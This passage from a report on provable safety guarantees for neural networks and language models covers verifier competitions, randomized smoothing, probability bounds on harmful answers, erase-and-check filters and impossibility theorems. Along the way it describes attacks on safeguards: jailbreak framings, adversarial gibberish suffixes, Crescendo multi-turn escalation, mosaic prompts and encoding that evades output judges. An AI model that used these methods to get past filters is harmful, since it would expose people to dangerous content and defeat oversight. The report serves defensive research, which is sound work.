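| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a tiny change to every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
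| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The label survives changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives tiny changes to the pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Progress since Reluplex is clearest in checks of the aircraft networks. Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished. Three tools can now complete all 186 checks with a limit of under two minutes each. A quarter of the checks produce counterexamples, so these networks violate some of the rules people wrote for them.

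The difficulty of a question depends on the network's design as well as its size. α,β-CROWN answered every question about VGG-16 but only 61.5% of those about vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder because their attention layers multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines fit products less well than they fit ReLUs. The transformer set was also harder because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, had removed questions that a simpler method could easily prove. Even these questions were about simplified networks with two or three layers, which labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and they allowed each colour value to change by only one step out of 255.

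Another tool, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this is weak evidence that the problem is solved. Ladner and colleagues warn that the set contains hardly any questions with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could go unnoticed. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers to other questions as incorrect.

Companies seldom publish the size of their best closed models. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the largest of the vision transformers. A language model also runs once for every token it writes, whereas the image classifiers run once per image.

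Some researchers have begun to apply related methods to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for certifying that the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input text shift slightly. At a shift of 0.002, the method certified 40% of the samples. With a smaller safety margin, it certified 54%, but some of those certificates were wrong. The researchers chose the larger margin by experiment, so the results are not a proof, even for one token.

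### Whether to trust the verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro argued that nobody needs to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small and simple program can check the proof. Most neural network verifiers report that a property holds without supplying a proof that can be checked this way, so the user has to trust a large program full of numerical shortcuts. In a competition where NeuralSAT came fourth, the organisers marked 94 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one such answer. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a verifier reports that a property holds.

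This matters more now that AI can write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second, over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It had no answers marked wrong, which is impressive, but a regulator who relied on such a tool would have only its record to go on.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while a computer rounds every result, so a proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs. When the organisers checked counterexamples in 2026, they fixed the version of the software that ran each network, because a different version could change the verdict in borderline cases. The rounding differences are tiny, but an attacker could look for inputs where they matter.

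### Guarantees from random noise

A very different method scales to larger networks because it uses only their outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn an ordinary classifier into one with a robustness guarantee. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

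Suppose the most common answer has probability at least pA and every other answer has probability at most pB. Then the new classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance R of the original:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pB is 1 − pA, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). For example, if σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, R is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

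The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily. An attacker who moves the input by a distance d can reduce the winning answer's probability, but never below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ(s) is the share of a normal distribution below s standard deviations. This lower bound falls to Φ(0), or 50%, at d = 0.64, so the answer cannot change for any smaller d.

However, nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so developers have to estimate it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993. The proven formula then gives a radius of about 1.23 for σ = 0.5, but there is a 0.1% risk that the sample was misleading and the guarantee is false.

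Sampling is sounder in smoothing than in a test of prompts. A developer who tests 300,000 prompts has to assume that attackers will use similar ones. With smoothing, the developer generates the noise, so the noisy copies are a random sample from the distribution the formula requires, and the theorem covers any change an attacker could make within the radius.

The radius is small, though. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues built a classifier that was both correct and certified on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size could shift a single colour value by half its range, or shift each of the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input by about a third of one brightness step. The method also must run the classifier many times for each image, and the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original.

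### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN works from a network's weights without using any knowledge of what they do. Someone who understood how the network does its job might be able to write a much shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this idea on a transformer with one attention layer and almost nothing else, whose task was to output the largest number in a list.

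The obvious way to prove this is to run the network on every possible list, which would mean about 17 million runs if each list had four numbers from 0 to 63. But if researchers have worked out that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies that number to the output, they can prove limits on each part separately. They show that larger numbers attract more attention than smaller ones, and that the copying part reproduces whatever gets the attention. This requires checking small groups of numbers instead of complete lists.

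Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. They also found that an explanation can be graded by how tight a bound it allows on the network's accuracy, since more faithful explanations allow tighter bounds. If the account of the mechanism is wrong, the proof is still valid, but its bound is too weak to be useful.

Gross and colleagues ran into what they call structureless errors. Besides the mechanism researchers understand, a network's weights contain small deviations with no apparent pattern. These may largely cancel out when the network runs, but a proof has to allow for them all pushing in the worst direction, and these allowances add up. The researchers suggest that future work might have to settle for arguments about typical behaviour, which would give up the main advantage of a proof. Their bounds also cover only average accuracy,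 so they would not rule out the rare failures that attackers look for.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-ups to this method, from 2024 and 2025. Related methods have since been applied to real language models, one layer at a time. Researchers often interpret a layer by training a simpler network, whose units have readable labels, to imitate it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how these labels can mislead. In its example, an auditor sees labels about cultivating a pathogen and blocks a request. After a small change of wording, the strongest labels are about workplace culture, and the same auditor would let the request through.

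Ladner and Althoff therefore use verifiers to put a sound bound on the difference between a layer of GPT-2 and its replacement, for every point in a region around the original text. They reduced the bound by about 90% by retraining one replacement network with verification in mind. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest labels that the label would survive every change in the region. Verifiers cannot yet track a set of inputs through the whole model, so they had to construct the region separately for each layer, and each proof covers only a single layer. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards.

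### A stable answer and a safe answer

Most of the properties in the competition are versions of local robustness, which means that the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. This is a sensible requirement for an image classifier, because a stop sign with a few altered pixels is still a stop sign. A developer might similarly hope to prove that a model that refuses a particular dangerous request also refuses every slight variation of it.

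The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to this. Their makers suggest that verified classifiers could act as filters for larger systems, and one of the two classifiers deals with questions to medical chatbots. Software first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The makers generated paraphrases of a sentence, converted them in the same way, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier had to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, but in 61% of them it found a counterexample, a point in the box that gets the wrong label, although the makers had trained the classifiers specifically to resist such changes to the input.

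A counterexample here is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so the filters may do better in practice than the counterexamples suggest. The proofs may overstate how well the filters work, because the proofs cover paraphrases that somebody generated, and an attacker's own wording may fall outside the box. They also don't cover the software that turns sentences into numbers.

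Robustness also doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. A model that gave detailed help with every request about anthrax would be perfectly robust. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certificates from randomized smoothing to measure the strength of attacks. It searches for an altered image that the classifier gets wrong, and treats the attack as stronger if the certified radius around that image is larger.

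A small change in wording can also make a large difference in danger. "How do I kill anthrax spores?" and "How do I grow anthrax spores?" differ by one word, and a good model should treat them differently. The dangerous question translated into Welsh would hardly resemble the original text, so no small region around the English sentence would contain it. Even small regions are a problem for GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next token 21% of the time.

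The collision-avoidance rule has a more useful form. The network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course, so the rule covers a region defined by the danger itself rather than by distance from an example. Engineers can describe that region with a few inequalities on five numbers. To prove in the same way that a language model refuses dangerous requests, a developer would need an equally exact description of which texts are dangerous requests.

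## Proving limits on what a language model will say

Nobody has an exact description of every dangerous request, but a developer can instead pick one prompt and prove a limit on the probability that the model answers it harmfully. The developer still needs a harm judge, but only has to run the model and read the probability of each possible next token, rather than analyse the inside of the network as the verifiers in VNN-COMP do. The method therefore works on models with tens of billions of parameters.

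### A tree of possible answers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) arranges all the possible answers to a prompt as a tree. The tree starts from the empty answer and has one branch for each possible first token. Each branch splits again for the second token, and so on until the answer ends. The probability of a branch, or of a whole answer, is the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to it. Running the model once at any branch gives the probability of every possible next token.

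The whole tree is far too large to search, so BEAVER explores part of it and sorts what it finds into three groups: answers the harm judge has accepted, answers that violate the rule, and unresolved branches. Their probabilities add up to 1, which gives two bounds on the chance of an acceptable answer:

lower bound = P(accepted)

upper bound = P(accepted) + P(unresolved) = 1 − P(violating)

The method calculates the lower bound as if every unresolved branch will turn out badly, and the upper bound as if every one will turn out well. The true value therefore lies between them, however early the user stops the search.

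Suppose the prompt asks for Ken's email address, and the judge rejects any answer containing it. This example treats each phrase as a single token to keep the tree small.

| Runs of the model | What the latest run shows | Accepted | Violating | Unresolved | Chance of an acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | The answer starts with "Sorry" (0.80), "I can't" (0.14), the address (0.04) or something else (0.02) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 to 0.96 |
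| 2 | After "Sorry", the answer ends (0.78) or continues (0.02) | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| 3 | After "I can't", the answer ends (0.12) or continues (0.02) | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 to 0.96 |

After three runs, the chance of an acceptable answer is between 0.90 and 0.96. The branch with the address immediately counts as a violation because nothing the model writes later can take the address back. This shortcut would not work with a judge that accepted a dangerous sentence if a correction followed.

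BEAVER always opens the most likely unresolved branch next, which is why it tried "Sorry" before "I can't". The user sets a tolerance, and the search stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above it. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order can reach the tolerance in fewer runs. A branch is never more likely than the one it extends, so any method has to open every unfinished branch with a probability above the tolerance, and BEAVER opens only those.

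The probabilities of all branches of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of those branches can each have a probability above 0.001. BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs to reach that tolerance for answers of up to 32 tokens.

The small branches that BEAVER leaves unresolved can still have a large combined probability. In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked to list some files and answers with a computer command. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight runs, while a third of the total probability is still unresolved.

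### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used three tasks:

- Email addresses: the prompt gives the name of someone in the email archive of Enron, a collapsed energy company, and asks for the address. The judge rejects any answer that contains one of 3,294 addresses from the archive.
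- Insecure code: the model continues a program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. The judge is a set of 64 pattern-matching rules.
- Abusive text: the model finishes a sentence chosen to provoke abuse. The judge is Detoxify, a small classifier that scores text for toxicity.

For each task, they drew 300 prompts that combined these requests with jailbreak instructions. One set told the model it was part of an automated data-recovery system. Answers were limited to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, which is a sentence or two.

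BEAVER labels a prompt risky if it can prove the chance of a violation is above 10%, and safe if it can prove the chance is below 10%. If the lower bound is below 10% and the upper bound is above it, the prompt remains undecided.

| Model | Email addresses: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Abusive text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
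| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On insecure code, BEAVER certified 592 prompts as risky across the five models and 214 as safe. Three of the models had almost no safe prompts on abusive text. The split between risky and safe was more even on the email task. A model's results on one task did not reliably predict its results on the others. For example, Qwen3-4B did best on abusive text but was about as likely as Gemma to write insecure code.

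The researchers compared BEAVER with a method that samples whole answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On abusive text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, using less than a quarter as many model runs. On insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many. For email addresses, the two methods gave nearly the same labels, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs. The gap in certified prompts is widest for abusive text because abuse can take so many forms. Each sampled answer adds only its own tiny probability to the total, whereas BEAVER can count every answer that shares an opening as soon as that opening contains an abusive word.

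This comparison makes BEAVER look better than it should, because it requires sampling to give the same certainty as a proof. With 2,500 runs, one could sample 78 full-length answers. If 50 of them were abusive, the true rate would almost certainly be above 10%. A proof adds little when harm is that common, but it would be much more useful for showing that harm is rare.

### How much a "safe" label allows

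A prompt labeled "safe" may still have almost a 10% chance of producing a violation. At that rate, someone who sent it ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

A regulator could ask for a stricter threshold than 10%. But to prove that the chance of a violation is below 1 in 100,000, BEAVER would have to reduce the total probability of the unresolved branches below that figure. Wadhwa and colleagues' most thorough test, on Qwen3-4B with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, still left an average probability of 0.15 unresolved for insecure code and 0.18 for abusive text. Each tenfold cut in the tolerance took five to seven times as many runs but reduced the unresolved total by less than half.

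Refusals are hard to certify because a model can word them in thousands of slightly different ways, each too unlikely for BEAVER to follow to the end. The problem was clearest in reasoning models, which write out a chain of working before they answer. On the abusive text task, 301 of the chains sampled from one such model ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify the answer that followed as safe for only one of them. A developer could probably make certification much easier by training a model to refuse with one fixed sentence.

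Models that reason before answering leave another gap, because BEAVER bounds only the answer that follows a given chain of reasoning. The researchers had to sample the chains, 50 for each of ten prompts. With one model, seven of the ten abusive text prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

The labels also depend on how the software chooses tokens. The main tests sampled from the model's raw probabilities. When the software always took the most likely token, 215 of Qwen3-4B's insecure-code prompts were safe, 85 were risky and none were open, because each prompt then had only one possible answer. A company can lock this setting for its own service, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it, and the proof would no longer apply.

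Length is a more serious problem for biological weapons, since useful laboratory instructions would be far longer than 32 tokens. The number of branches grows with the length of the answer, and Wadhwa and colleagues leave longer answers to future work. BEAVER also treats an answer that reaches the length limit as complete, so a model that opened with 32 harmless tokens and then gave dangerous instructions would pass.

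The proof assumes that the harm judge, Detoxify, is correct, so an abusive answer that Detoxify misses counts as acceptable. It also takes the model's probabilities as given, although they vary slightly from run to run. When the researchers repeated the same test, between three and six of the 300 labels changed.

Within these limits the method is practical. It takes about two minutes per prompt, and a developer could easily run it before release. Outside testers could not run it on most commercial models, because they would need the model's full next-token probabilities.

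### Exact proofs of harm

A search of the same tree can be limited to harmful answers. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find, which gives a sound lower bound on the chance of harm. This method can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, because it doesn't confirm that any answers are harmless. Bengio and colleagues described the same asymmetry in ordinary tests for dangerous capabilities.

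The researchers use the network's internal activity to decide where to search. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model, and record the numbers inside the network as it processes each one. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages is a direction associated with harm. The search favours branches that are fairly likely and whose internal activity points in this direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the bound is still correct because it counts only the harmful answers found, each with its exact probability.

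In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive for a bomb. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful output, and showed only that the chance of such output was probably below about 5%. With the same budget, the search proved that the chance was at least 4 in 10 million.

A number like that is hard to use. For Microsoft's Phi-4, which got a version of the question about "peaceful purposes", the proven minimum rate of harmful answers was about 2 in 100 trillion. If that were the true rate, a service that received the prompt a billion times a day would produce one harmful answer about every 120 years on average. But the true rate could be far higher, and sampling ruled out only rates above about 26%.

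The harm judge in these experiments was just a list of three chemical names. Another experiment used a prompt requesting software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and its list included Scapy, a common tool for working with network traffic. Some answers that counted as harmful warned that hacking is illegal before mentioning Scapy. The bound is exact, but it covers only the chance that a listed word appears.

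Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' search and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, for two models. The search certified 51 of the 200 cases as risky, while BEAVER certified 92. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Nazeri and colleagues designed their search to find very rare harm, and the test only checked whether harm was more common than 10%. Their search also produces a set of harmful answers that a developer can immediately train the model against.

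A developer who would accept an estimate can also measure rare harm by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, weighting each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the real model. An answer that the unsafe version is 100,000 times as likely as the real model to write counts for 1/100,000. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low, so it is not a bound.

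### Filters that undo small changes

An attacker can change the prompt, and a proof about the original wording then no longer applies. By 2023, researchers had shown that a computer could search for strings of apparent gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. Adding 20 tokens of this gibberish made GPT-3.5 answer up to 84% of the harmful requests.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It uses an ordinary filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The filter checks each prompt in full, then with the last token erased, then with the last two erased, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the system blocks the prompt.

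Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request P, and an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the filter flags it. This argument holds for every possible string of up to d tokens and doesn't require knowing how the filter works.

Attackers can also put the extra tokens elsewhere in the prompt, and covering those cases takes more checks. For a prompt of 100 tokens, with up to 20 added at the end, the system has to check 20 shortened versions. If the 20 could form a block anywhere in the prompt, it would have to check about 1,800. If an attacker could scatter even six tokens through the text, the number would rise to about 1.3 billion. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, which used shorter prompts and a small, fast filter, the check for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. Checking a random 30% of the versions with tokens erased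 from the end was very fast and caught over 90% of attacks, but this shortcut doesn't guarantee detection.

The defence can only be as good as its filter. Kumar and colleagues certified 92% detection with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier. These figures are the filters' detection rates on unaltered harmful prompts. The 100% comes from a test on 120 prompts from the same collection as the classifier's training prompts.

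Erasing words can make a safe prompt look harmful, so the filter may reject harmless requests. For example, "How do I make a bomb disposal suit?" becomes "How do I make a bomb" without its last two words. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training the classifier on shortened versions of safe prompts, and it accepted about 98% of safe prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, accuracy fell noticeably as the number of erased versions grew.

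The guarantee covers an enormous number of prompts, but all of them are known requests with a few tokens added. If an attacker rewords or translates a request instead, erasing tokens will not recover the original.

### Every prompt, one answer at a time

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that covers every possible prompt. It is designed for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. The method uses a second, smaller model, called the guide, which is trained only on text about the permitted subject and never sees the user's prompt.

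The main model proposes an answer, and the system compares its probability under the two models. If the main model finds the answer far more likely than the guide does, the system rejects it and tries again, up to T times. For an answer of N tokens, with a strictness setting k, the system accepts only if:

P(answer | prompt) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(answer)

Here G(answer) is the probability that the guide gives to the answer. The chance of producing a particular answer on one try is therefore never above the right-hand side, and over T tries it is at most T times as large:

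P(system gives this answer | any prompt) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(answer)

The limit does not depend on the prompt, so no jailbreak can raise it. If a guide model trained on Shakespeare gives a specific piece of tax advice a negligible probability, the system will almost never produce that exact advice, whatever the user types.

The weakness of these limits is that each applies to one exact string of tokens, and the same advice can be worded in a huge number of ways. Suppose 45 of the tokens in a 50-token answer could each take ten forms without changing the meaning. That gives 10^45 versions, and if the limit for each is 10^−45, the limits add up to 1, which rules nothing out. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum over all forbidden answers is intractable, so they check the limits on a finite sample of off-topic text.

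The method also needs a clear boundary between permitted and forbidden subjects. Shakespeare and tax advice are easy to separate, but a guide for a general assistant would have to learn microbiology, and it would then probably assign fairly high probability to some dangerous microbiology too.

### Collections of prompts and long conversations

Most developers would want to make a claim about more than one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from larger collections they generated automatically. For email addresses, they combined each of 50 requests with 200 sets of instructions to make 10,000 prompts. Because the sample was random, its results support a statistical claim about the whole collection.

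With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts are risky for each of the five models. For insecure code, the figure is at least 27%. For abusive text, the lower bound ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. The true shares may be higher, because open prompts count as not risky.

These certificates are about harm, but a developer could compute the same kind of limit for safe prompts and claim that a model behaves acceptably on most prompts in a stated collection. That would be useful for comparing models, but it would be weak evidence of how a model responds to attackers, who do not choose prompts at random.

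Conversations are harder still. An attacker can start with innocent questions and move gradually towards the dangerous one, as in an attack called Crescendo, which has achieved near-perfect success against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, show how quickly a guarantee for single turns weakens. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever came before, the guarantee for k turns is:

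P(all k turns are safe) ≥ p^k

With p = 0.95, the guarantee falls to 60% after ten turns and 8% after 50. Keeping it at 90% or above would require ending the conversation after two turns.

Liu and colleagues try to improve on this with a property they call safety persistence, which means that, with probability at least β, a turn leaves the conversation safe and preserves most of its distance from unsafe territory. The guarantee then becomes β^k, which is better if β is larger than p. But any turn that meets both conditions is a safe turn, so β can never exceed the true worst-case p. The new bound can therefore be an improvement only if the estimate of p was too low. The researchers also estimated β by sampling, so any gain depends on a measurement.

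The formal guarantee covers only small edits to a reference message, up to five characters in the main experiments. The Crescendo attack changes the subject of the conversation, so it falls outside the guarantee. In tests on six models, conversations under a Crescendo-style attack stayed safe more often than the bounds required. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the models will stay safe under such attacks.

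### What a developer could claim

With these methods, a developer could support the claim that a model refuses a particular prompt, as long as the answer is short and the claim allows a fairly high chance of failure. To extend the claim to every prompt that seeks dangerous help, the developer would first have to define a specific set of prompts, such as a collection of 10,000 or a list of known requests with up to 20 tokens added. Emde and colleagues avoid restricting the prompts, but they have to restrict the answers.

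None of this would show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. A BEAVER certificate applies only to the exact weights that the developer tested, so it no longer holds once someone retrains the model. The certificates also don't address whether releasing the model makes an attack more likely. The judges in these experiments checked for email addresses, risky lines of code, abusive language and the names of chemicals, but didn't measure whether an answer would be of practical use to anyone.

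## Theorems on what cannot be guaranteed

Better tools might overcome some of the obstacles described so far, such as slow verifiers and loose bounds. But researchers have proved that some guarantees are impossible with any tool. Each theorem's assumptions determine whether it affects a developer who wants to release a chatbot.

### Programs that nobody can judge in advance

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. For any proposed procedure, someone could write a program that it gets wrong. The program runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, stopping if the prediction is "never stops" and looping forever if the prediction is "stops".

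Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as deleting the user's files. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, any program M can be turned into a new program that first runs a sealed-off copy of M and then deletes the user's files if M stops. The new program deletes the files exactly when M stops, so a procedure that always recognised file-deleting programs would solve Turing's problem.

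Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied Rice's theorem to filters for language models. Since models can write programs, no filter can block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. They acknowledge, however, that the theorem does not strictly apply when prompts, answers and memory are all limited. A fixed network does a limited amount of computation for each token, and developers limit the number of tokens, so in principle someone could check every possible prompt and answer, although there are far too many to do so in practice. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that developers should build AI systems that are guaranteed to stop, instead of trying to check arbitrary ones afterwards.

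The theorem becomes more relevant when a model can write programs and run them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program and, if it finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether such an agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program will finish, which nobody can do in every case. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, a computer could always find the answer, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. The paper also shows that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so approving each one would not establish that the combination is safe.

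### Confirming harm and confirming safety

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads a program's code and decides whether to let it run. The program must never perform some forbidden action, such as opening a safe. If a program breaks this rule, the gatekeeper can confirm this by running it until the safe opens. But no method can confirm the safety of every program that follows the rule.

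His example is a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18 but have not proved the conjecture, so nobody can currently certify this program as safe, however long they watch it run.

Pérez-Acle requires every approval to come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He proves that any reliable set of approval rules n bits long fails to approve some safe program of about the same length. That program searches for evidence of its own safety under the rules and opens the safe if it finds any. Reliable rules can never approve the program, because it would then open the safe, so it searches forever and the safe stays closed. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026)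 similarly concludes that every formal verifier leaves some complex but compliant cases uncertified.

With a time limit, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program in isolation until the limit. However, a gatekeeper who is always right will need about that long for some programs, so reading the code is not reliably faster than running it.

These results concern the worst case, the most difficult program anyone could write, rather than most programs from some stated source. Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial, not typical". He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which only 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones whose status he could establish. But when he wrote programs to defeat particular gatekeepers, every gatekeeper that used less than the full time limit failed.

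He suggests writing requirements around something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed record before it acts, because evidence can confirm that it happened. A regulator could impose a rule like this on AI agents, but compliance would show only that the agent had completed the step. Evidence cannot, in general, confirm that an agent follows a rule such as "never helps with a weapon."

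### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a limit that applies to language models without tools. They treat the model's probabilities as a mixture of a part that behaves badly and a part that behaves well:

P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

Training can make α, the weight of the bad part, extremely small. But a prompt changes the weights. If the prompt is much more like something the bad part would write, the model's continuation will also come mostly from the bad part. Suppose each sentence of the prompt is e^β times as likely under the bad part as under the good part. After n sentences:

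odds of the bad part = α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

If α is 1 in a billion and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by about 148. After five sentences, those odds are about 72 to 1. If further training made α a thousand times smaller, one or two more sentences would offset that.

The theorem guarantees that a prompt of the following length exists, measured in sentences:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

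Here ε is how far the model's average behaviour score may remain above the level assumed for the bad part. Under this formula, making a behaviour rare gives little protection, because the length of the necessary prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The developer's standing instructions to behave well lengthen that prompt roughly in proportion to their own length. Generating several answers and choosing the best-behaved one helps less, because the extra length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

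The proof assumes that the bad part stays bad after every prompt, and that its text can be told apart from the good part's at any length. Real models may not divide so neatly. Wolf and colleagues could not extract a bad part from a real model, so as a substitute they trained a copy of a Llama 2 chat model to be disagreeable. Prompts written by the copy made the original disagreeable after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. But being disagreeable takes no expertise, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether prompts can elicit laboratory instructions.

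For a release requirement, the theorem means that a very low rate of harmful answers to ordinary prompts does not show that the rate is low for every prompt. Wolf and colleagues point out that limiting prompt length could in theory prevent the problem. With the numbers above, the limit would have to be about four sentences, which is too short to include a report that a user wants summarised.

### Harmless answers that are harmful together

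A harm judge that judged every individual answer correctly could still allow harm. Suppose the code to a safe is 4719, and the judge blocks any answer containing all four digits but allows answers containing two. A user can get 47 in one conversation and 19 in another. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. It works if each piece is permitted on its own and the user knows how to combine the pieces.

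The judge could also block the pieces, but people have good reasons to ask for two-digit numbers. It could keep a record of what each user has received, but that record would have to cover other accounts and other sources, since the user could get half the code elsewhere. A developer can therefore show that every individual answer is harmless without showing that the service gives no uplift.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a stronger result about single answers. Under two assumptions, a judge who sees only the model's output must block every answer or none. They assume that the model can rewrite its output in any code the user chooses, and that a coded version of a forbidden answer is also forbidden if the user can decode it. For any forbidden answer and any permitted answer, some code turns the forbidden one into the permitted one. The judge cannot tell whether the user knows that code,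 so the judge must block the permitted answer too.

This proof is valid, but the second assumption is very strong. If a code turns "the cat sat on the mat" into a page of instructions, the instructions may effectively be in the codebook, and the user gains little from the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers would usually need a general method such as encryption, because they don't know the answer in advance. The example of the safe doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is a bigger problem for developers.

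*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), a review of these results, describes a proof by Mattsson and colleagues with a similar conclusion. Using game theory, they show that if an AI system cannot distinguish well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the well-meaning users also helps the malicious ones.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

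Developers often use a small, fast program to filter prompts for a much larger model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no such filter can work. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. One person can create such a puzzle quickly, but nobody else can solve it without a long series of steps, even using many computers in parallel.

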